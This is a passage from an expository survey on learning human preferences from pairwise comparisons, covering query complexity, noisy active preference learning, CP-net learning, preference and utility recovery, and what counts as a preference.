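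The answers within the large blocks are so inconsistent that any order contradicts at least a fraction ε² of the pairs there. In an extreme case, the answers look like coin tosses and even the best order gets nearly half of them wrong. This inconsistency is also why random sampling works within the blocks. Because every order already has an error of at least ε², an additional error of ε³ increases the total by a factor of at most 1 + ε. A sample of order (n log n)/ε⁶ pairs is enough for that precision.

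Ailon gives the total number of questions as n times a polylogarithmic function of n and 1/ε, but the theorem's bound for finding the blocks is of order n(log n)⁵/ε⁶, which is polynomial in 1/ε. For very large n this is far below the number of pairs, but it doesn't guarantee any saving for 1,024 flats. Even without the factor 1/ε⁶, and with a hidden constant of 1, n(log₂ n)⁵ exceeds the number of pairs until n reaches about 16 million. Finding the best order within a large block also remains computationally hard. Ailon suggests using features at that stage, by training a support vector machine on the sampled answers and the order of the blocks.

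### Outcomes with known positions

Features can reduce the number of questions far below the sorting limit. Jamieson and Nowak give the example of an optician who asks which of two lenses is clearer. There are millions of possible prescriptions, but the optician knows how they relate and needs only a few answers.

Jamieson and Nowak assume that each outcome has a known position in m-dimensional space, and that the person prefers whichever outcome is closer to an unknown ideal point. If flats differ only in floor area, each answer shows whether the ideal area is above or below the midpoint between two flats. With 1,024 flats, there are 523,776 midpoints if no two coincide, and binary search among them finds the whole ranking with 19 questions.

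With two dimensions, such as floor area and distance from the centre, each question corresponds to a line halfway between two flats. The answer shows which side of the line contains the ideal point. The lines divide the plane into about 137 billion regions, one for each possible ranking, so the learner needs at least 37 questions. With n flats and m dimensions, the number of rankings grows like n^(2m), and the minimum number of questions grows like 2m log₂ n.

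Their algorithm takes the outcomes in random order and goes through the pairs that each new one forms with the earlier ones. It asks about a pair only if the dividing line crosses the region that may still contain the ideal point, since otherwise the whole region is on one side and the answer is already clear. After k outcomes, the probability that a new pair requires a question is of order 1/k². The next outcome forms k such pairs, so it adds on the order of 1/k questions on average, and the total grows like log n. Jamieson and Nowak prove that the average number of questions is at most of order m log n if all possible rankings are equally likely.

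Some arrangements require many more comparisons. Even in two dimensions, a region can have n − 1 sides, and the learner then has to ask about every side to rule out the neighbouring regions. *Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries* (2020) studies the corresponding problem for a teacher, who knows the ranking and has to describe its region with comparisons.

In simulations with 100 outcomes and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the minimum number of questions. Jamieson and Nowak also tested an error-tolerant version on human judgements of the similarity between 100 sounds. Repeating a question may produce the same mistake, so this version compares both outcomes with others that may lie between them and takes a vote.

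With the sounds placed in two dimensions, the learner used 14.5 per cent of the pairs and disagreed with people on 31 per cent of all comparisons. The fitted positions alone disagreed with people on 23 per cent, so most of the error came from the assumption about positions. Asking fewer questions added 8 percentage points.

### Using comparisons to predict likes and dislikes

*Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that must predict which films or restaurants a person likes. It can ask whether the person likes an item, or which of two items they prefer. In the model, the person likes an item if a weighted sum of its features passes a threshold, and likes it more the higher the sum is.

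With two real-valued features, a learner that asks only about likes and dislikes may have to ask about every item. Adding comparisons reduces the number of questions to order log n. In each round, the learner asks whether the person likes each of 30 random items, then uses comparisons to find q, the least liked of the items the person likes. If the person also likes p and r, moving from q towards either one never lowers the sum, so the person must like every item in the angle between those two directions. The same reasoning works in reverse for disliked items. Each round has a probability of at least one half of settling at least half of the remaining items.

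Kane and colleagues generalise this idea with the inference dimension, the smallest k such that, in every set of at least k items, the learner can infer whether the person likes one of the items from the answers about the others. It is 3 for one real-valued feature and 5 for two. The learner needs at most order k log k log n questions to classify n items. For PAC learning, the number of questions grows like log(1/ε) if the inference dimension is finite. If it is infinite, the number is at least of order 1/ε in the worst case, so choosing the questions gives no such improvement.

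The inference dimension is already infinite for three real-valued features, because the items can be arranged so that all the remaining hypotheses rank them in the same way, which makes comparisons useless. Such an arrangement is impossible with yes-or-no features. If there are N of them, a learner that uses comparisons can learn the person's opinion of all 2^N items with order N² questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas a learner without comparisons may have to ask about every item.

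Bad arrangements are also rare in random data. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) proves that, under weak conditions on the distribution, a random set of n items almost always contains an item whose label the learner can infer from the rest. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) uses this average-case version of inference dimension to design efficient algorithms for classes whose inference dimension is infinite.

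The method could also predict pairwise choices, because when a weighted sum determines preferences, each choice gives a halfspace label for the difference between the two options' vectors. But to compare two difference vectors, the learner must ask, for example, whether the person prefers Q to C more strongly than QB to 0. People may find this hard to answer, and Kane and colleagues warn that algorithms that use overly rich questions can perform poorly in practice.

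### Choosing questions when answers are noisy

If answers vary at random, the learner also has to decide how many answers to collect for each pair. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) consider a fixed set of pairs, such as pairs of language-model responses. They assume a Bradley–Terry or similar model in which the score gap is a weighted sum of features. The learner tries to predict the more likely answer for every pair.

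Many earlier methods ask about the pair whose score gap is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun argue that this wastes questions on pairs where the preferred option is already clear. Suppose the learner estimates a gap of 2 ± 1 for one pair and 0.1 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its sign isn't in doubt, so the next question should be about the second pair. Their greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error and picks the pair with the largest result.

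They illustrate the saving with m pairs that each depend on a different feature. One pair has a small gap ε, and the others have a gap of 1. A method that only reduces uncertainty spreads its questions almost evenly and needs order m/ε² answers, whereas the greedy rule needs order m + 1/ε². For m = 10 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 1,000 and 110, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ge and colleagues' bounds for utility weights had left open whether choosing pairs reduces the number of noisy answers needed, and in this example it does.

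Zhao and Jun also give a more complex algorithm with a guarantee. It works in rounds and stops considering a pair once its sign is clear. The main term in its bound is

ρ* = min_λ max_z V_λ(z)/(w · z)²,

where λ is the share of questions given to each pair, z is a pair's difference vector and w is the true weights. V_λ(z) is the variance of the estimated gap for z, multiplied by the number of questions. The bound is therefore high if some pair has a small gap that other pairs give little information about. Zhao and Jun prove that no method can improve on ρ* by more than a factor that depends on the largest score gap.

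The other terms in the bound can be much larger. For 100 pairs with 15 features and δ = 0.05, the formula requires more than 5 million answers for the initial stage alone. The version that Zhao and Jun tested started with 75 answers, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

On Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between responses, with 50 labels requested at a time, the greedy rule consistently produced more accurate models than five alternatives, including random selection. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps improved accuracy slowly at first but eventually came close to the greedy rule. A standard method that reduces overall uncertainty started well and then improved little. Models trained with the greedy rule also picked better responses from sets of eight, as scored by two other reward models, although some differences were within the margin of error.

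Asking only about near-ties can fail badly. In a simulation, 40 of 100 pairs were near-ties that all depended on nearly the same combination of features. The method that always chose the pair with the smallest estimated gap kept asking about these and did much worse than all the others, because it learned little about the remaining features. Asking many questions about near-ties is also worthwhile only if the learner has to get every pair right.

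### Learning a CP-net by asking questions

To learn a CP-net exactly, the learner has to discover which features affect the preference over each feature. Koriche and Zanuttini study this problem with two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner picks two outcomes and asks whether the person prefers the first to the second. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete CP-net, and the person either accepts it or gives a counterexample, a comparison that the network gets wrong.

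A user can answer an equivalence query without inspecting a CP-net. For example, Susan's robot can choose an outfit using its current network and see whether she changes anything. If she changes one item, the two outfits form a swap that serves as a counterexample.

The next table shows how the robot could learn Susan's taste in shirts. The first two rows follow Koriche and Zanuttini's example, and the last two continue it. The robot already knows that she prefers black jackets, but each time some clothes are in the wash.

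| Robot's choice (jacket–trousers–shirt) | Susan's change | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|
| black–black–white | red shirt | Red is better |
| black–white–red | white shirt | The trousers matter: red is better with black ones, white with white ones |
| white–black–red | white shirt | The jacket matters too: white is better with a white jacket and black trousers |
| white–white–white | red shirt | Red is better when both are white |

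On the second occasion, the robot learns that its rule about red shirts has an exception, but not what causes it. The outfits on the two occasions may also have different coats, hats and shoes. The robot finds the cause by binary search. It asks whether Susan would prefer a red shirt with the second outfit if the coat, hat and jacket came from the first. She would not. It then asks the same question with the trousers from the first outfit as well, and she would. Only the trousers changed between the two questions, so they must affect the choice of shirt.

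Every counterexample leads to a new rule or a new parent, and finding a parent takes at most ⌈log₂ N⌉ membership queries for N features. A network with r rules and e arrows therefore needs at most r + e + 1 equivalence queries and e⌈log₂ N⌉ membership queries. Susan's network has six rules and two arrows. The table shows that irrelevant features add few queries to the total.

| Features in total | Equivalence queries, at most | Membership queries, at most |
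|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 9 | 20 |
| 1,048,576 | 9 | 40 |

All the membership queries are swaps, and the guarantee assumes the counterexamples are swaps too. If each feature has at most one parent, the learner can also use counterexamples whose two outcomes differ in several features.

Equivalence queries alone are not enough. Suppose there are 1,024 features and Susan prefers a red shirt only when ten particular features are all present. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. If the learner proposes a network that never predicts red, the counterexample may be an outfit with every feature present, which rules out no set. If the network predicts red in some situation, the counterexample may have only 20 features present, which rules out the 184,756 sets of ten among those 20. Even a million such counterexamples would leave nearly all the sets possible. The learner could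 avoid this only by proposing tables with more than a million rows.

In Koriche and Zanuttini's proof, the number of parents grows with the number of features. Their result therefore does not contradict the result described above on efficient learning from random swaps, which assumes a fixed limit on parents.

### Using membership queries alone

Alanazi and colleagues study learning from membership queries alone, which are easier to use in practice. They calculate the teaching dimension, which is the number of examples a teacher needs to distinguish the hardest-to-teach hypothesis from all others in the class. This is a lower bound on the number of membership queries a learner needs in the worst case, because the answers that identify a hypothesis could also serve as a teacher's examples.

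For ten yes-or-no features with no limit on parents, the teaching dimension for swaps is 5,120, the total number of swaps. Suppose the person always prefers each feature to be present. Another CP-net, in which one feature depends on all nine others, could match these preferences on every swap but one. A teacher who left out that swap could not rule out this other CP-net.

For ten features with at most one parent each, the teaching dimension is between 20 and 29. The learner can ask about each feature twice, once with all the other features present and once with all of them absent. If the answers agree, the feature has no parent, and if they differ, a binary search finds the parent in at most four more questions. This takes at most 56 questions in total. Alanazi and colleagues prove that their algorithm for such networks is close to optimal and extend it to networks whose features can have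 more parents.

A learner without equivalence queries must ask about each feature to find out whether it matters, so the number of questions grows at least in proportion to the number of features. If the learner can use equivalence queries, irrelevant features add almost no questions, because they never cause a counterexample.

Alanazi and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, their algorithm for networks with at most one parent per feature can handle missing or wrong answers, even if an adversary chooses which answers to corrupt. In such networks, the learner can check an answer by asking about similar swaps instead of repeating the question. If there are ten features, each swap has nine similar swaps, each of which changes one of the other features in both outcomes. Because the swapped feature has at most one parent, at most one of these changes can affect the true answer,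 so the majority of the nine answers is still right if three of them are corrupted.

### What people can answer

People may answer the most informative questions badly. Koriche and Zanuttini cite a review of consumer research by Green and Srinivasan, which found that people can compare options meaningfully only if the options differ in very few features. This favours swaps. But a learner that asks only about swaps gets no information about how the person trades one feature against another, and a CP-net leaves many such trade-offs open. As calculated earlier, a CP-net without parents on ten features orders only 11 per cent of all pairs, even if the learner has identified it perfectly.

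Sorting ends with comparisons between neighbours in the ranking, which are the least reliable comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. It therefore reduces 5.2 million comparisons to about 9,000 only if people can distinguish between almost equal flats without error.

Some methods also rely on repeated questions, which a person may answer from memory. Zhao and Jun's algorithm with a guaranteed error bound repeats all its chosen questions at the end, because the bound holds only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers used in the final estimate.

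Chosen pairs may also differ from the pairs that matter later. This does no harm if the hypothesis is exactly right, because it is then right under every distribution. But suppose the flat-hunter likes balconies only in quiet flats, and the learner assumes a weighted sum. If the learner asks about balconies only in quiet flats, the answers will fit that assumption, and it will wrongly predict that the flat-hunter likes balconies in noisy flats too.

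The learner can guard against this by testing its hypothesis on random pairs from the distribution that matters. If the hypothesis predicts 29 answers in a row correctly, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error is below 10 per cent. The same kind of test can replace an equivalence query, since any wrong prediction is a counterexample. For Susan's network, nine rounds of at most 52 random swaps, together with the membership queries, are enough for 90 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence.

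## Does predicting choices mean that the preference has been found?

A learner can predict almost every answer correctly and still be wrong about a comparison that matters. Suppose one learner scores flats with 4 points for being quiet, 2 for being central and 1 for having a balcony, while another uses 4, 3 and 2 points. The first ranks Q (quiet only) above CB (central with a balcony), by 4 points to 3, and the second ranks CB above Q, by 5 points to 4. They agree on the other 27 pairs.

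Suppose that a website compares Q with CB once in every 1,000 pairs. The finite-class bound for rankings of the eight flats was 137 random comparisons at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A sample of that size has an 87 per cent chance of missing this pair. Whichever learner is wrong about it has an error of 0.001, well within the permitted 0.1. But if Q and CB are the last two flats on offer, this comparison decides where the flat-hunter lives. The PAC guarantee does not ensure that the learner is right about any single rare pair. The learner would need 2,995 random comparisons for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this one.

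The example separates four aims that a learner might have.

| Aim | Measure of success | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Predict answers on the same kind of pairs | Few mistakes on new pairs from the website | Either set of points is good enough |
| Predict answers on other kinds of pairs | Few mistakes on pairs from another source | Depends on how often the new source compares Q with CB |
| Recover the whole relation | The right answer for every pair | Requires the answer for Q and CB |
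| Recover the utility or rules behind it | The right points or rules | Impossible from these flats, because 5, 2 and 1 points give the same ranking as 4, 2 and 1 |

A guarantee for one source of pairs extends to another only if the two sources are similar. If no pair is more than c times as likely in the new source as in the old one, an error of at most ε on the old source means an error of at most cε on the new one. Suppose an estate agent compares Q with CB in half of all questions, 500 times as often as the website does. To guarantee 90 per cent accuracy on the agent's questions, the learner needs ε = 0.0002 on the website's. For weighted sums, this raises the finite-class bound from 76 comparisons to about 37,800, although asking the flat-hunter directly about Q and CB would take only one question.

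### When is one preference close to another?

A learner can recover the whole preference relation over finitely many outcomes by asking about every pair, but with continuous features it can only hope to approximate the relation more and more closely. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, give conditions under which estimates from finite experiments converge to a single true preference.

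Their notion of closeness is closed convergence. Roughly, two preferences are close if people who hold them make the same choices from similar pairs, except when the options are nearly tied. If the flat-hunter prefers 70 m² to 60 m², then once there is enough data, every estimate must prefer all areas near 70 to all areas near 60. The estimates may still be wrong about 70 m² and 69.99 m². Unlike prediction error, this standard ignores how often each pair occurs, so good predictions on common pairs cannot make up for a lasting mistake on a rare one.

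More data do not always bring an estimate closer in this sense. Chambers and colleagues give a counterexample with options numbered from 0 to 1, which we can read as balcony sizes, with 0 for no balcony. The person prefers larger balconies, but the learner assumes only that the preference is continuous and has no wide bands of indifference. The learner chooses a utility function that falls in a straight line from 1 at size 0 to 0 at size 1/k, then rises in a straight line to 1 at size 1.

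This function fits every answer so far if all the balconies in the questions were larger than 1/k. When a smaller one comes up, the learner can increase k and fit the data again. But each fitted function ranks having no balcony above having any balcony except the largest, which it ranks equal to having none. As k grows, the estimates converge to a preference under which having no balcony is exactly as good as having one of any size.

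The same estimates predict choices very well. If the sizes in each pair are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the function is wrong about one pair in k, so at k = 100 it is right 99 per cent of the time. Its prediction error approaches zero as k grows, but it never captures the preference for a balcony over none.

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018) prove a more extreme result in *Preference Identification*, an earlier version of the work. Whatever the true preference, a learner that assumes only continuity can fit all the answers at every stage and still converge to complete indifference. Given continuity, the answers for every pair of rational numbers would determine the whole preference, but any finite list of questions leaves gaps in which a continuous function can rise or fall steeply.

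### How monotonicity helps

The problem disappears if the learner knows that the person prefers more of each feature. Suppose the person chooses a flat of 60 m² with a 5 m² balcony over one of 50 m² with an 8 m² balcony. The person must then prefer any flat larger than the first on both counts to any flat smaller than the second on both counts. Each answer therefore settles a whole region of pairs, and as the questions become more closely spaced, only near-ties remain undecided.

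Chambers and colleagues derive this from a more general theorem. It requires the class of possible preferences to be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. Each preference must also be locally strict, meaning that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options arbitrarily close to x and y for which the preference is strict. This excludes indifference between all options, which would fit any answers in an experiment that forces a choice. Finally, the experiment must eventually include options arbitrarily close to every possible option and compare every pair it includes. Under these conditions, estimates from the class that fit the answers converge to the same preference, however the learner picks among them.

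Recovery in this sense is possible even for some classes that are not PAC learnable, such as max–min expected utility with three or more states. A risk-neutral max–min person always prefers an act that pays more in every state, so the theorem for monotone preferences applies. The estimates therefore converge if the experimenter spreads the questions widely enough, but the theorem does not give the number of questions this takes.

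Chambers and colleagues also allow for noise. The pairs are random, and the person chooses the preferred option with a probability above ½, which may differ from pair to pair. The learner picks the preference that contradicts the fewest answers. Its estimates converge to the true preference with high probability if the distribution covers the whole set of outcomes and ties have probability zero. If the class also has finite VC dimension, the sample size needed to come within a distance η is at most of order

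ln(1/δ)/r(η)².

Here r(η) is the smallest difference between the share of answers that the true preference matches and the share that any preference at least η away from it matches. Recovering the true preference therefore takes many comparisons when very different preferences lead to nearly the same answers.

For expected utility over lotteries with three prizes and a constant error rate, the paper gives a bound that grows like 1/η¹⁶, which is much too pessimistic. When the lotteries are uniformly distributed, two such preferences at distance η disagree on a share of pairs at least proportional to η, so the general formula gives a bound of order 1/η². Learning to predict choices is then similar to learning the preference, because the pairs differ in every direction. When the pairs don't differ in every direction, random pairs may give no information about the weights, as Ge and colleagues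 showed.

### From the preference to the utility function

Decision theorists often prove that a preference has only one utility function of a certain form, apart from the choice of zero and unit. They take this to mean that choices reveal the utility function. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that uniqueness is not enough to recover the utility function from finite data.

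Suppose the flat-hunter chooses between lotteries over the flats 0, C and QC, and maximises expected utility with utilities of 0, 1 and 3. As its kth estimate, the learner divides the three utilities by k and adds the same constant to each. Every estimate gives the right preference over all lotteries. But the differences between the utilities shrink towards zero, so in the limit all three flats have the same utility. Requiring the squares of the utilities to add up to 1 doesn't prevent this. At k = 1,000, the utilities 0.576, 0.577 and 0.579 meet that requirement.

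The remedy is to fix two points on the utility scale. For choices involving monetary payments, Chambers and colleagues give the smallest payment a utility of 0 and the largest a utility of 1. They prove that, with this scale, the estimated utilities converge if the estimated preferences converge to the true one. So do other parts of the model, such as the set of priors in max–min expected utility.

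For noisy choices between bundles of goods, they define the utility of a bundle x as the number u(x) such that the person is indifferent between x and a bundle with u(x) units of every good. With n answers and a class of VC dimension V, the error in the estimated utility is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

C(K√(V/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n))^(1/D),

where C and K are constants. The exponent makes this bound shrink slowly. If the person's preference between two bundles never changes when both grow or shrink by the same factor, D is twice the number of goods. With two goods, halving the bound takes 256 times as many answers. The theorem also assumes that the probability of a correct answer stays above some fixed number greater than ½, even for near-ties. This excludes the Bradley–Terry model.

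All these results assume that the true preference belongs to the class. If it does not, the utility function that best fits the data may be unique and still misdescribe the person, as when a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to cyclic choices.

### Different rules with the same comparisons

Even the answers to all possible comparisons may not reveal which rules a person follows. In the rule language, "quiet ≻ central" and "not central ≻ not quiet" entail the same comparisons. Two people could therefore make the same choices between flats, one holding the first rule because they value quiet more than a central location, and the other holding the second because they would rather live far out than put up with noise.

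Preferring shorter rules does not clearly settle which of the two to choose. Both mention two features. If negations count towards length, the first rule is shorter, but only because the features are defined as "quiet" and "central". If they were defined as "noisy" and "remote", the second would be shorter.

Equivalent sets of rules can also differ in length. As in the earlier example, adding "quiet ≻ not quiet" to the rules "central ≻ not central" and "quiet ≻ central" changes no predictions. But if the person stops caring about a central location as such, and the learner deletes "central ≻ not central", only the longer version still entails that Q is better than 0.

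A learner that chooses the shortest set of rules is therefore adding an assumption to the data. This has some justification for prediction, because the finite-class bound is lower for short sets. But the bound gives no reason to think that the person follows the shortest of several equivalent sets.

### Predicting only what all compatible models imply

A more cautious learner predicts an answer only if every hypothesis that fits the data gives that answer. In the opening example, such a learner would make no prediction about Q and CB even if it had the answers to the other 27 pairs.

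*Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023) develops this approach for preferences between sets of items, such as flats described as sets of features. The model gives values to some features and combinations of features, and a flat's utility u is the sum of the values of those it contains. For a fixed list of features and combinations, linear programming can determine whether x is better than y under all values compatible with the observed comparisons. The program minimises u(x) − u(y) while requiring the preferred option in each observed comparison to have a utility at least 1 higher than the other. If the minimum is positive, the learner predicts that x is preferred.

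The learner isn't told which combinations matter. If it considered every possible list of combinations, the models could represent any ranking, and those that fit the answers would all make the same prediction only when it follows from the answers by transitivity. Gilbert and colleagues therefore consider only the simplest models that fit.

Even these may make opposite predictions. Suppose the only known answer is that the flat-hunter prefers Q to B. A positive value for quiet alone would explain this, and so would a negative value for a balcony alone. The first implies that QB is better than 0 and the second implies the opposite, so the learner makes no prediction about that pair.

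The predictions also depend on what counts as simple. Suppose the only known answer is that QB is better than Q. This could be explained by a positive value for a balcony or by a positive value for the combination of quiet and balcony. If simplicity means having few values, the two explanations are equally simple. The learner makes no prediction about B and 0, because the second explanation makes them equally good. If simplicity means avoiding large combinations, only the first explanation remains, and the learner predicts that B is better than 0. This prediction is wrong if the person wants a balcony only in a quiet flat, so agreement among the simplest models does not guarantee a correct prediction.

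Gilbert and colleagues first minimise the size of the largest combination, then the number of values, and then the total size of the combinations. Their method has three steps:

1. Find one of the simplest models that fit the answers.
2. Look for an equally simple model that fits the answers but does not rank x above y.
3. Predict that x is better than y if there is no such model.

An algorithm can find the smallest possible size for the largest combination in polynomial time, but deciding whether a given number of values is enough is NP-complete. The method therefore uses mixed-integer programming, which can take exponential time in the worst case.

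In an example from Gilbert and colleagues, a person ranks all 16 subsets of four items and dislikes having three particular items together. A model that gives a value to every combination of up to three items has 14 values, but five are enough to reproduce this ranking: one for each item and a negative one for the three together. By checking every possibility, they found that any model that reproduces the ranking must include these five. Models with more values can reproduce it too, so the ranking shows which values are necessary but not that the person attaches no value to other combinations.

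With enough data, a learner may lose little by being cautious. For strictly monotone and continuous preferences, Chambers and colleagues prove that as the questions cover more of the outcomes, either no preference in the class fits the answers any longer, or all those that fit become arbitrarily close to each other. In the second case, the learner eventually has to abstain only on near-ties.

### Is a preference more than a pattern of choice?

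Whether a learner has found the preference also depends on what a preference is. Chambers and colleagues write that economists disagree about this. Some think of a preference as something within a person that guides their choices. Others hold that preferences are just choices, and that it is meaningless to speak of preferences over options the person never chooses between.

On the first view, choices are evidence of an underlying state. The flat-hunter may prefer CB to Q without ever having compared them, and a learner that is right 99.9 per cent of the time may still be wrong about that preference. The convergence theorems give conditions under which experiments can approximate the underlying preference, but they don't show why the person has it. Two people whose rules are "quiet ≻ central" and "not central ≻ not quiet" could be in different states, and we would need other evidence to find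 out, such as their explanations or how their choices change when their circumstances do.

On the second view, these rules are two descriptions of the same preference, and there is nothing more to find. Chambers and colleagues are sympathetic to this view and argue that their results are useful to its supporters too. Economists want to give advice and make predictions about options a person has not yet faced. By assuming continuity, they can extend the preference from observed choices to these options, and the shrinking set of compatible preferences limits how wrong the extension can be.

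A milder version of the second view counts the choices a person would make as well as those they have made. Chambers and colleagues write in this spirit that preferences encode the choice a person would make from each pair. On this version, there is a right answer about Q and CB even if nobody ever offers the flat-hunter that choice. People who hold it can agree with the first side about what it takes to predict answers and recover the relation, but they disagree about whether there is a further fact about which utility function or rules lie behind the relation.

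The two sides also understand mistakes differently. If a preference is a pattern of choice, a mistake can only be a departure from the usual pattern, so someone who chooses Q over CB 60 per cent of the time prefers Q. If a preference is instead an underlying state, a person could choose against it most of the time, for example out of habit. The convergence theorems for noisy answers rule this out by assuming that people are always more likely to choose the option they prefer.
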